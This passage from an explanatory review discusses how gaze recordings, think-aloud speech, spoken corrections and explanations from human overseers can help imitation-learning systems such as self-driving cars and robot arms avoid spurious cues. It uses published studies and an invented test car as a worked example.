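Both studies found that gaze helps only if its weight in the loss is small. In Pani and Yang's experiments, the average success rate was 90.8 per cent at a weight of 0.001, 82.2 per cent at 0.01 and 41.6 per cent at 10. Pani and colleagues found the same pattern on real robots, where success fell from 73.5 to 58.0 to 38.0 per cent as the weight increased. With a large weight, training rewards the model mainly for attending to where people looked rather than for choosing the right movement.

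Engineers who choose the weight by prediction error on held-out recordings that still contain the spurious cue may favour one too small to stop the learner relying on it. They need to compare weights in trials where the cue is misleading. The values also don't transfer between methods. Even within one method, they can vary by task. GABRIL uses a weight of 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving.

### Maps made without recording anyone

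If a model can work out what matters in an image, an eye tracker may be unnecessary. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoFocus-IL* with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. They gave it 25 frames from each demonstration and asked for a description of the task and a list of objects that might appear. A separate detector found those objects in every frame. The vision-language model then received selected frames, each with the action the expert took at that moment, and chose the objects that mattered for that action. The chosen objects became the peaks of a map, much as gaze points do in GABRIL.

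Gong and colleagues trained on GABRIL's driving demonstrations and compared their method with six that used the recorded gaze. On the training routes, their method's driving score was 62.4 (standard error 3.9), just over 2.2 points above the best gaze method. On new routes it was 30.2 (standard error 2.8), just over 1.7 points above. Both leads are smaller than one standard error, so the two approaches seem to have done about equally well. Cloning scored 47.8 on the training routes and 12.2 on new routes.

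They also ran the test with a spurious cue, drawing a red circle for the brake and arrows for steering and throttle along the top of the image. Their method again had the highest scores, though GRIL came close on the training routes, but the cue reduced their method's score on those routes from 62.4 to 44.7. Drivers don't need to look at the icons, so a sensible map would leave them out, but the network still learnt to use them to some extent.

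Gong and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm, adding irrelevant objects to the background to create confusion. Over two tasks, cloning succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts without these objects and 1 of 20 with them. Their method succeeded in 15 of 20 without them and 13 of 20 with them. The difference is large, though each result comes from only 20 attempts. The experiment had no gaze recordings, so it doesn't show whether gaze would have done as well.

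The driving comparison has an important weakness because the maps and the training method changed together. Gong and colleagues used a different loss from GABRIL's and didn't try it with human gaze. Their results also depended heavily on how they built the maps. Leaving out objects from earlier frames lowered the score by 12.7 points on average, far more than the gap between their method and the best gaze method. Putting the recorded gaze through the same procedure would give a clearer answer.

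The vision-language model's maps nearly tied with gaze, even though the model had no information about where the driver looked. It had only the learner's images, the expert's actions and its own general knowledge. If its maps work as well as gaze, then much of what the learner gets from gaze on these routes is general knowledge, such as that traffic lights and pedestrians on the road matter, which a model can supply without gaze data.

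Gaze data should help more when the image contains several plausible causes. Suppose the driver of the invented test car brakes when a pedestrian is at the kerb and a car ahead is slowing. A vision-language model given only the image and the fact that the driver braked could reasonably mark both as causes. A gaze recording might show that the driver was watching the pedestrian and hadn't looked at the other car for several seconds. A benchmark would need many such scenes, each with a known cause, to measure this advantage.

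### Copying over time

Printing the previous action on the image puts a cue that is normally spread over time in one part of the image. Without the symbol, a learner can often still work out the previous action from consecutive frames or from the car's speed, and learn to repeat it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this the copycat problem and say that GABRIL is not designed to solve it.

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while the camera records two frames a second. The right action is to keep braking in the first 59 frames and to pull away in the last. A learner that follows the rule "if the car is standing still, keep braking" gets 59 of the 60 frames right, but it never pulls away. Training on the driver's gaze may teach the learner to attend to the traffic light, but it can't mask out the car's lack of motion, because the learner can detect that from the lack of change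 across the whole image.

A good result on the previous-action test therefore shows that gaze can turn a learner away from a misleading object in a particular place, but not that it will stop a car from copying its own recent behaviour. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that future work could also use gaze to prevent this copying. For example, the moment a waiting driver looks up at the light might help a learner identify the frame in which the action changes.

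### No test with a hidden cue

None of these experiments includes a cue that only the person could perceive, and most of the designs rule one out. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told their participants to look only at the monitor. Their Atari players saw the game at full resolution, while the learner received small greyscale images. A fine detail or a colour could in principle have been a hidden cue, but the researchers didn't test this. Gong and colleagues used the same driving recordings.

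In GazeAct, Pani and colleagues' operators saw only one of the policy's three camera feeds at a time, so the learner had more visual information than they did. This is a sensible way to collect clean training data, but it excludes cases where the person sees something the policy can't, such as when a safety driver sees a cyclist that the car's camera misses.

Pani and Yang blanked out one of the robot's cameras, and success fell by about 30 points whether or not the policy had trained with gaze. This test resembles the case of a hidden cue, but both policies had all their cameras during training, whereas a hidden cue is missing from the learner's recordings from the start.

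The experiments also didn't involve overseers in the usual sense. The people recorded were playing, driving or operating the robot throughout, so there was gaze to record before almost every action. A safety driver acts only occasionally and, as the studies of Autopilot found, looks away from the road for longer when the automation is on. The closest case is a simulation in which Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of people watching demonstrations. Training on that gaze raised the success rate from 57.9 to 69.6 per cent, so gaze can be useful even when the person isn't in control. But the demonstrations were all successful, so the people watching had nothing to correct.

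A direct test would give a driver in a simulator a second screen showing the view beside the car, and leave that screen out of the learner's input. Some takeovers would follow a hazard planted on the main screen, and others would follow a cyclist planted on the second screen. If the gaze loss works only by changing how the learner uses its own image, it should help with takeovers prompted by the main screen but not with those prompted by the second screen.

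## Having overseers speak while they supervise

The gaze record may show nothing unusual when a driver takes over because of a siren, or because the car took the same bend too fast last week. But the driver could say "siren" or "that bend again". Researchers collect such remarks through concurrent think-aloud, in which people speak their thoughts while doing a task. It is difficult to get people to speak without changing how they think or slowing their reactions.

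### Speaking a thought and explaining it

The usual method comes from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who distinguished three levels of speech. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, summarise them:

- At Level 1, people say what is already in their mind as words, such as the intermediate results of mental arithmetic.
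- At Level 2, they find words for something they are attending to in another form, such as an image. This may slow them down, but it shouldn't bring anything new to mind.
- At Level 3, they say something they weren't attending to, such as the reason for an action. They have to remember it or work it out, and this displaces what they were thinking about.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report and count only Levels 1 and 2 as thinking aloud. A safety driver who murmurs "road closed" while reading a sign is speaking at Level 1. Saying "bike, left" after seeing a cyclist in the mirror is Level 2, and "I braked because it never gives cyclists enough room" is Level 3.

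Much of what a driver notices is spatial, so most useful remarks will be at Level 2. Psychologists disagree about whether such remarks are harmless. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty in which thinking aloud made people less successful at spatial tasks but not at verbal ones.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, compare thinking aloud with explaining one's thinking. People who think aloud mostly speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves. People who explain their thinking put it in order, check that a listener could follow, and tend to choose methods that are easy to describe. Explaining also often changes their performance, usually for the better.

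Even if speaking improved overseers' performance, that would be a problem, because the recorded interventions would no longer be typical of their silent work. Hertzum and Holmegaard note that giving reasons can shift people from looking for the best option to looking for the one they can best justify. This could also affect safety, since a driver who expects to justify every takeover may hesitate to act on a vague sense that something is wrong.

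To prevent this, Ericsson and Simon tell participants to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. Participants first practise on simple problems, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads. Hertzum and Holmegaard also had people count the windows in a friend's home, name 20 animals, and take a pen apart and put it back together. If someone fell silent for more than 30 seconds, the experimenter said only "keep talking", because asking "why did you do that?" would have invited an explanation.

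An instruction for a safety driver could read:

> While you supervise the car, say whatever is going through your mind. Single words are fine. Talk as if you were alone, and don't explain anything. Driving comes first. If you need to act, act, and start talking again when you can.

The last two sentences depart from laboratory practice, where the experimenter reminds participants to keep talking when they fall silent. On the road, a reminder could come just as a hazard appears, so the experimenter should give one only when traffic is quiet. A driver who voiced every doubt about the car could also frighten a passenger, so the driver would probably start to hold back or explain. Ericsson and Simon make a similar point about doctors, who would frighten patients by voicing every possible diagnosis.

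In the invented test car, a recording might look like this, with times measured from the intervention onset:

| Time | What the driver says or does |
|---|---|
| −11.2 s | "Green … fine" |
| −4.6 s | "Bike, left" |
| −1.3 s | "Is he …" |
| 0 | Brakes |
| +1.1 s | "Whoa" |
| +3.8 s | "He was coming across and it wasn't slowing down" |

The most useful remark is "bike, left" because it refers to something outside the forward camera's view, it comes before the takeover, and an analyst could check it against video from the side of the car. The sentence at 3.8 seconds is less useful, although it seems more informative, because the driver gave this reason after the event and may have put it together from what happened next.

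### Whether speaking changes the supervision

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined the results of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did not. For plain think-aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who stayed silent.

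The size of the improvement is less clear. Hertzum and Holmegaard report, from the same analysis, that explaining accounts for 24 per cent of the variation in performance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.49, which is surprisingly large. If the reported figure is actually a correlation of 0.24, explaining accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

Both kinds of speech tended to make tasks take longer. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports an increase of about 20 per cent across ten of the research firm's own usability studies. People using a website can still finish a task if they take 20 per cent longer, but a driver approaching a pedestrian doesn't have that extra time. A result of "no effect on performance" from self-paced tasks therefore offers little reassurance about driving.

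Fox and colleagues found no sign that time limits made thinking aloud more disruptive, but they thought the studies with limits had given people enough time. To test time pressure directly, Hertzum and Holmegaard asked 32 people to break four-digit codes, half of them while thinking aloud. Some tasks allowed 25 seconds per guess, and this limit didn't change the effect of speaking.

Participants who thought aloud responded more slowly to interruptions. In most of the tasks, a signal appeared or sounded every 15 to 25 seconds, and participants had to leave the code and match some shapes. Those thinking aloud took 3.71 seconds on average to respond, compared with 3.38 seconds for the others. They may have noticed the signals later or taken longer to switch tasks. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 4.6 metres in the extra 0.33 seconds. The comparison is loose, because a safety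 driver is already watching for trouble rather than solving a puzzle, but taking over the car also requires a quick response to something unexpected.

The closest evidence comes from commentary driving, in which drivers say what hazards they see and how they will respond. Police forces have long considered it good training. *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator* (Crundall, Andrews and colleagues, 2010) reports a benefit for learner drivers, and *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers* (2009) reports one in a video test.

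Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, found that people giving a live commentary while looking for hazards responded significantly later than an untrained group who stayed silent. They tried a shorter, clipped commentary in a second experiment, and present both experiments as evidence that commentary can slow responses, so using fewer words is probably not a complete solution. Practice doesn't remove the delay either.

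Commentary demands more than thinking aloud, because the driver has to announce plans and look for things to mention. Plain think-aloud may therefore interfere less with the task. But a team that wants usable recordings will be tempted to ask people to name hazards and give reasons, which turns think-aloud into commentary.

Studies of other fast-changing tasks give mixed results. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a simulation by Dickson, McLennan and Omodei in which people fought a forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their decisions did worse than those who stayed silent. Those who only thought aloud scored in between, not reliably different from either group. By contrast, McGeorge and Burton, in *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task*, found that people controlled a changing system better when they voiced their reasoning. Earl, Mavin and Soo (2017),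 in *Demands on cognitive processing*, studied pilots in simulators and concluded that thinking aloud during complex tasks may sometimes interfere with pilots' thinking and compromise safety.

The evidence on commentary is the most relevant to safety drivers, and it is unfavourable, so a team should test continuous speech in a simulator before asking drivers to attempt it in traffic.

### Why speech comes late

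Even if speaking did no harm, overseers would often not finish saying what they had noticed before they took over. Suppose the driver notices the cyclist one second before braking and immediately starts to say, "There's a cyclist coming up on the left and the car isn't slowing down." At two and a half words a second, those 14 words take 5.6 seconds, so the driver would finish 4.6 seconds after braking. "Bike, left" would take 0.8 seconds, so the driver could finish saying it before braking.

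People also often decide before they speak. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 people how thinking aloud had affected them during a half-hour search task. One complained of spending time "narrating what I'd decided to do after deciding to do it". Eight said it divided their attention, including one who kept wondering whether it was time to speak again. These are people's own impressions of a desk task, and others said speaking helped them focus.

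When an overseer takes over without speaking, the silence is weak evidence about why they intervened. According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols*, a long silence can mean that the person is under heavy mental load or that the activity has become automatic. Both are plausible in a takeover. An experienced driver, for example, may brake for a cyclist without any thought they could put into words. Ericsson and Simon report that experts can voice their planning and reasoning, but their main example is chess players choosing a move, who have far longer to think.

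The delay also matters when engineers match speech to video. If the driver says "bike" 1.5 seconds after seeing one, the bike may already be out of the picture. It is safer to search the preceding few seconds of video for the object and, if possible, use the gaze recording to find when the driver looked at it.

Asking the driver for a single word is one way to reduce the delay. The driver should choose the word freely, because a fixed list, such as "front", "side", "behind" and "sound", forces them to sort the cause into a category while reacting to it, which is closer to describing than to thinking aloud. A free word such as "bike" is harder to process automatically but easier to say.

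A driver who speaks continuously can instead name the cue before the takeover, as with "bike, left" in the example. This works best for hazards that develop slowly, but speaking burdens the driver for the whole journey, even though only a few seconds of the recording may matter.

The least intrusive choice is to let the driver stay silent and play a short prompt once the car is under control, perhaps five seconds after the takeover begins. "What was in your mind just before you took over?" is a better prompt than "Why did you take over?" because the driver has to recall a thought instead of finding a reason. The answer is still a memory, so the log should label it as one and keep it separate from remarks made before the takeover began. This is the best starting point for a safety driver in traffic, who can still say single words whenever they come naturally.

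Timing is less of a problem for someone who reviews a language model's answers, because the reviewer can stop reading to talk. Many of the reviewer's thoughts are also already in words, so speaking mainly makes the review take longer. A robot operator is more like a driver if the robot keeps moving, but can speak more freely if the robot can safely pause.

### Training driving systems on commentary

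Wayve, a British self-driving company, recorded expert drivers on British roads commenting on their driving as they went. It used these remarks, with video and driving data, to train LINGO-1 (2023), a model that describes driving scenes and answers questions about them. Its successor, LINGO-2 (2024), generates commentary and also drives.

Like most of the people in the gaze experiments, these drivers were in control throughout. Much of an overseer's recording would instead be remarks about a car that is driving correctly. Those remarks can still serve as a baseline, as ordinary glances do in gaze recordings.

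Commentary can help with causal confusion in a way that gaze can't. A driver who looks at a traffic light may be reacting to its colour or to a pedestrian in front of it, and saying "red" shows which. Like gaze, commentary can't make up for cues the learner is unable to sense, and it can also mislead. A learner that has only a camera but trains on the word "siren" may learn to say it on streets where drivers happened to hear one. Before training, engineers should separate remarks about things the learner can sense from those about things it can't.

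### Judging a recording

A team can assess its recordings by counting how many takeovers have a useful remark, how late the remarks come, and how many of them can be checked. For the 200 takeovers of the invented test car, the results might be:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Takeovers with a remark about the scene within five seconds of the onset, divided by all takeovers | 120 of 200 (60%) |
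| Delay | Start of the first word that names a cause, minus the onset | Median of +1.4 s |
| Checkable remarks | Remarks that name an object or event another recording could confirm, divided by all the remarks counted under coverage | 84 of 120 (70%) |

An analyst can check a remark that names a cause, such as "Bike, left", but not one like "whoa". The delay from takeover to remark is negative if the driver names the cause before acting, and the analyst should report how often that happens, because the median delay may not show it. The analyst should also report coverage, the share of takeovers with remarks, for each type of hazard. If drivers talk about slow hazards and fall silent during sudden ones, a learner trained only on takeovers with remarks will get too few examples of sudden hazards.

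A remark can be stronger evidence of a hidden cue than a glance, but the absence of a remark can be weaker evidence against one. Suppose the driver names something outside the camera's view in 20 of the 50 takeovers with a hidden cue and, mistakenly or irrelevantly, in 3 of the other 150. The probability of a hidden cue after such a remark is 20/23, or 87 per cent, compared with 57 per cent after a side glance in the earlier example. Without such a remark, the probability is 30/177, or 17 per cent, compared with 8 per cent without a side glance.

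The team also needs to compare the recordings with silent sessions. The same drivers should cover the same routes in both conditions, in random order, so the team can compare how often they take over and where they look. The team can best measure reaction times in a simulator, with hazards planted at known moments. The test has to be large enough to detect a small delay. Hertzum and Holmegaard found a difference of a third of a second using 32 people and 2,475 answered interruptions. A trial with three drivers and a few dozen takeovers could easily miss a delay of that size.

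## Learning from spoken and written corrections

A correction tells the learner to do something differently, whereas thinking aloud isn't addressed to anyone. Some robots can already act on a spoken correction within seconds and use it for training later, but they may do so without identifying why the person spoke.

### What a correction can carry

A correction can give a changed action, a changed goal or a reason. "More to the left" changes the action without mentioning the cue. "Not that cup" changes the goal and implies that the cup was the cue, but the cue might be that the cup is cracked or belongs to someone else. "There's a child behind the van" gives a reason that names the cue.

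Most corrections in robot research are actions or goals. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, collected directional corrections such as "tilt down" and referential ones such as "towards the blue marker". Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, list the 50 most useful commands for a robot that packs a bag. The commands include "move to the left" and "shake the bag", and none gives a reason.

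Stating the reason for a correction matters more in the invented test car than when a gripper has just closed on empty air, where a reason may seem unnecessary. The driver could say "slow down" because of a pedestrian in the camera's view or a siren outside it. If the driver says only "slow down" at all 200 takeovers, the words add nothing to the brake pedal data.

### How a robot learns from "move to the left"

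Shi and colleagues' robot has two arms, four cameras and two policies. The high-level policy looks at the images and chooses an instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy receives the images and the instruction, and moves the arms. The robot learns from corrections in five steps:

1. An operator says what they are about to do, then does it by remote control. Software transcribes the speech and lines it up with the robot's movements. The operator presses one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction.
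2. Both policies learn by behaviour cloning. The low-level policy learns which movements go with each instruction, and the high-level policy learns which instruction goes with the last few seconds of images.
3. The robot works on its own, with a new instruction from the high-level policy every four seconds. A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and gives a correction, which temporarily replaces that instruction.
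4. The system saves the correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the person intervened to allow for reaction time.
5. The high-level policy trains again on the original data and the corrections together. The low-level policy stays the same.

Shi and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with 20 trials per evaluation. The table shows the smallest and largest gains over the original policy across the stages of each task, in percentage points.

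| Task | Recorded corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three items in a bag | 2,028 | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Making trail mix | 292 | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 348 | 15–25 | 15–25 |

The paper's introduction says that live corrections led to an improvement "from 15% to 50%". These numbers match the smallest and largest gains in the table, although the phrase sounds like a success rate that rose from 15 to 50 per cent. The original policy packed one item in 65 per cent of trials, two items in 20 per cent and all three in none.

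The corrections improved the robot even though they amounted to only 4 to 11 per cent of the original data. But the experiment measured only success at the tasks. The high-level policy learns when people tend to say "move to the left", just as a cloned driving policy learns when people tend to brake, so hidden cues can mislead it in the same way.

Shi and colleagues also use the foot pedals to help remove the seconds before each correction from the original training data, because those seconds probably contain a mistake. This stops the robot from copying mistakes, but an analyst looking for the cue that prompted the correction needs those seconds. A team that wants to do both can exclude them from behaviour cloning and keep them in the log.

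### Keeping a correction for later

In Cui and colleagues' system, LILAC, a correction affects only the current run. The person steers a robot arm with a two-axis joystick, and their latest sentence determines how the joystick moves the arm. After "tilt down a little bit", for example, the joystick tilts the gripper. A language model, GPT-3, classifies each sentence by whether it depends on the objects in the scene. If it doesn't, the system ignores their positions, so it can learn "tilt down" without examples for every arrangement of the desk.

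Twelve people each tried three of five desk tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf. They completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with a similar system that didn't accept corrections or with a robot that worked alone. Some participants used corrections for most of a task, moving the robot one axis at a time. They were using these corrections to steer, so not every correction should count as a sign that something had gone wrong.

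*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, which saves what it learns from a correction. A language model classifies the correction as applying to the whole plan ("open the drawer first") or a single movement ("a bit to the right"), and changes the plan or the robot's code to match. It then summarises anything that could help with later tasks.

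The researchers corrected the robot on one task, then gave it a related task and counted how many corrections it still needed. They compared DROC with a version that saved whole plans without summarising them.

| What the robot had to remember | DROC | Saved plans only |
|---|---|---|
| A user's preference | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is physically possible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| A fact about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

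These averages come from only three runs of each scenario. The last row is the most relevant to hidden cues. There, the robot had to remember that "white shelf is full" when it moved on from a book to a DVD. Its planner started with no information about the state of the objects, so the sentence supplied a fact that its input lacked. Words can therefore make up for a missing sensor, but only when someone is there to speak and only while the fact stays true. If somebody later clears the shelf, the saved sentence will be wrong and the planner will have no way to detect the change.

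ARCHITECT, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), saves each correction as a short rule or a piece of code, and loads all the saved rules whenever it writes a new policy. To be useful on the next street, a rule needs to include when it applies, as in "slow down when a van blocks the view of the pavement" rather than just "slow down". Whoever adds that condition has to know the reason for the correction.

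### Training on explanations

Explanations can also be a training signal. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this on a problem much like causal confusion. A software agent in a simulated room with four objects earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could find it by any one of these features. For example, it might be the only green object, the only triangle and the only striped object. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learnt to use.

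While the agent trained, a program generated short sentences about the object in front of it and about why its choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences. If p(w) is the probability it gave to each correct word w, the training loss was

L = L(reward) + λ Σ −log p(w)

where L(reward) stands for the ordinary losses of learning from reward and λ was about 0.03. The sentences were never part of the agent's input, so it didn't need them in the test. For each group of agents, the sentences mentioned only one feature.

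| Feature | Chosen in the test, no explanations | Chosen in the test, explanations about this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

A random choice among the three unique objects would give 33 per cent for each. Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, the easiest feature to learn. The rewards were the same for every group, so the explanations must account for the change. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, but the differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

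Lampinen and colleagues ran further controls on related tasks:

- **No explanations.** In rooms where the odd one out differed in a single feature, agents chose correctly 91.3 per cent of the time with explanations and 61.9 per cent without them. In a three-dimensional version, the figures were 92.7 and 29.5 per cent.
- **Irrelevant sentences.** Sentences that could have come from any room gave no benefit, so the extra work of predicting text doesn't explain the result.
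- **Sentences unrelated to the agent's behaviour.** If the sentences described the room but not what the agent was doing, it learned the basic tasks much more slowly. It failed to learn a harder version in which it had to experiment.
- **Explanations as input.** Giving the agent the sentences, without asking it to predict them, didn't help.

The third control suggests that remarks about a particular intervention will be more useful for training than general commentary on the scene.

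An overseer's explanations would be much messier than the program's, which were always correct, used a small vocabulary and were available throughout training. The three features the agents could rely on all led to the reward equally well, so the agents had no way to tell whether the explained feature was the one that mattered. A driver who consistently gave the wrong reason might influence a learner just as effectively, so it is important to know whether stated reasons are true.

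The learner must also work out what the words refer to. In the experiment, the combinations of colours and shapes changed from round to round, so the agent could discover which part of the image "green" described. In the invented car's recordings, every frame with the remark "pedestrian" might also show the lit "manual control" lamp. A learner with no prior knowledge of language could then predict the word from the lamp. To prevent this, the team needs remarks about pedestrians made while the lamp is off, or a vision model that already recognises pedestrians.

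### Naming what should not matter

A person can also tell the learner which features to ignore, but people are bad at guessing which ones caused it to fail. In a pilot for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* by Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), five people watched a simulated robot arm fail and tried to name the features responsible, and none did better than chance.

Peng and colleagues' method therefore suggests a feature for the person to judge. After a failure, the user demonstrates the right behaviour once. Software then edits the starting image, for example by changing an object's colour or removing it, and runs the policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest number of edits that satisfies

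|aₜ(edited) − aₜ(user)| < ε at every step t

where a is the action and ε is a small tolerance. If the robot can fetch a ceramic mug but not a glass one, the edit that works is a change of material. The user sees the result and says whether material should matter. If it shouldn't, the software copies the demonstration with every other material it knows, and the policy trains on the copies.

In a study with 20 participants, people identified the responsible feature significantly more often when they saw the edited version. When the feature did matter to the task, they recognised this 79 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply dismissing every feature as irrelevant. More accurate answers led to better policies after retraining. The method needs a list of features to try and software that can edit them realistically, which is much easier in a simulator than on a street.

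Peng and colleagues tested unfamiliar features and new distracting objects, but not a spurious cue from the training data. Their method could be adapted to such a cue by changing which frames it copies. Suppose the car's training set has 200 takeover frames with the lamp lit and 200 ordinary frames with it off. The driver says the lamp shouldn't matter, and the software adds a copy of each takeover frame with the lamp edited out. The lit lamp still appears only in takeover frames, so it still predicts a takeover. The software must also add a copy of each ordinary frame with the lamp edited in. Takeovers then make up half the frames whether the lamp is lit or not, so the lamp no longer predicts them.

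*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses words to choose the features in a robot's reward. The reward for a path τ is

R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ)

where Φ is a list of measurable features, such as the distance from a laptop, and θ gives each feature a weight. Demonstrations set the weights, and corrections change the list. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the method, FLEX, adds the laptop, broadens it to all electronics and removes features that don't matter, such as the distance from a wooden bowl.

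In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. The scenes contained harmless objects that a method could wrongly treat as important, but the researchers didn't deliberately add one that correlated with the right behaviour.

FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to interpret each correction, and according to the paper, this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. That is a serious weakness for explaining interventions, because engineers are least likely to guess unusual reasons themselves.

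| Work | What the words supplied | What the tests measured | Planted a spurious cue in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The next instruction | Task success | No |
| Cui and colleagues | A direction or target | Task success and users' ratings | No |
| Zha and colleagues | A new plan, movement or fact | Corrections needed | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Features to ignore | Users' accuracy, and success after a change of scene | No |
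| FLEX | Features to add, broaden or remove | Reward, with harmless objects present, and users' ratings | No |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Reasons generated by a program | Which feature the agent used | Yes, features that always coincided |

The strongest evidence that words can change which feature a learner relies on therefore comes from sentences that no person wrote. A direct test for overseers would combine human explanations of interventions with a spurious cue, such as the symbol for the previous action in the gaze experiments.

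### When the words match nothing in the image

If the overseer names a hidden cue, the learner's input contains nothing that the words refer to. Engineers can use this to find hidden cues, by searching the input for whatever the overseer named. In an invented example, the test car approaches a parked van and the driver brakes. Two seconds later the driver says, "There's a child behind the van." The driver had seen the child through the side window, outside the camera's view, before the child disappeared behind the van. The search could go as follows:

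1. Software transcribes the remark and selects the camera images from the five seconds before the intervention onset, because the words came after the event.
2. A language model picks out the objects, "child" and "van", and the relation between them, "behind".
3. A vision system looks for each object. DROC, for instance, uses one program to outline everything in an image and another, CLIP, to label each outline.
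4. The software compares the best candidate for each word with a minimum score of 0.5. The van scores 0.93. The best candidate for the child is a litter bin, which scores 0.12.
5. The log records "van: found" and "child: not found".
6. A person checks the images and any other recordings. If video from a side camera shows the child and the learner's images don't, the cue was hidden.

Without a minimum score, the software would always accept the best candidate and so label the litter bin as a child. LILAC has a similar weakness. It replaces each new sentence with the closest one in its training data, so that small differences in wording don't affect it. Cui and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone names an unfamiliar object, but the system might act on a sentence about a different object, and the log would show no failed match.

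Among these systems, FLEX comes closest to having a failed-match test. Before adding a feature, its language model decides whether the existing list already covers the correction. But the model compares the correction with a list of features, not with what the sensors can detect. On a robot without a microphone, "siren" would count as a missing feature, even though no code could calculate it from the camera images.

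A failed match can also mean that the vision system missed a visible object, the transcription was wrong or the driver was mistaken. Suppose the driver names an object after 80 of the 200 takeovers, and 20 of those 80 had a hidden cue. The vision system finds 90 per cent of the objects that are in view and wrongly "finds" 10 per cent of those that aren't. It then fails to find 18 of the 20 hidden objects and 6 of the 60 visible ones, so

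P(hidden | no match) = 18 / (18 + 6) = 0.75

After a successful match, the probability is only 2 in 56, or 4 per cent. If the vision system finds 60 per cent of visible objects, perhaps because it is dark, it misses 24 of them, and the probability after a failed match drops to 43 per cent. The team should therefore measure the system's accuracy on the kinds of object drivers name, at the distances where they name them. A person could also review every failed match, since there are only 24.

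False matches are harder to notice. If the driver says "bike" because of a cyclist beside the rear door, the software may match the word to a bicycle chained to a railing ahead and record the cue as visible. Checking direction and movement as well as the object's name would catch some of these errors.

Training on sentences that match nothing in the learner's input can teach it to give ungrounded explanations. Suppose the car's log has 12 takeovers beside parked vans. The driver said "child behind the van" after eight of them and "van pulling out" after the other four, but the images from the two groups look much the same. A learner that gives the most likely explanation will output "child behind the van" every time, without having detected a child. An engineer who reads that explanation could reasonably conclude that the car can detect children behind vans.

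The simplest precaution is to keep unmatched sentences in the log but leave them out of the explanation loss. The team could also train the learner to output "cause not visible" for these sentences, though it may overuse the phrase if the images look like those from other takeovers. Some unmatched reasons can become rules the learner can follow. Its images show the van but not the child, so engineers could train it to slow down wherever a parked van might hide someone.

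The same test works for a software agent that receives mostly text. Suppose a reviewer stops the agent from deleting a folder and writes, "That's the only copy." Engineers can search everything the agent had received for any mention of copies or backups. If they find none, the reason for the correction was missing from the agent's input, and training on the rejection alone may teach it only to avoid deleting folders.

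## Why reasons given afterwards can be wrong

A driver who brakes and explains two seconds later, "There's a child behind the van," may actually have braked because the van began to move, and noticed the child a moment later. People often sincerely report a plausible cause of their behaviour instead of the actual one, which psychologists call confabulation.

### Reasons that anyone could have guessed

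Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their view, someone asked for a reason looks for a plausible cause of the behaviour and reports that.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details independently. Four were in the file: whether it described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the researchers told readers that they would meet her or a different applicant.

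The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers could check these answers, because

true effect of a detail = average rating with it − average rating without it

A second group, the observers, said how they thought each detail would influence such ratings, without seeing a file. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

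| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the true effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about causes. They propose counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

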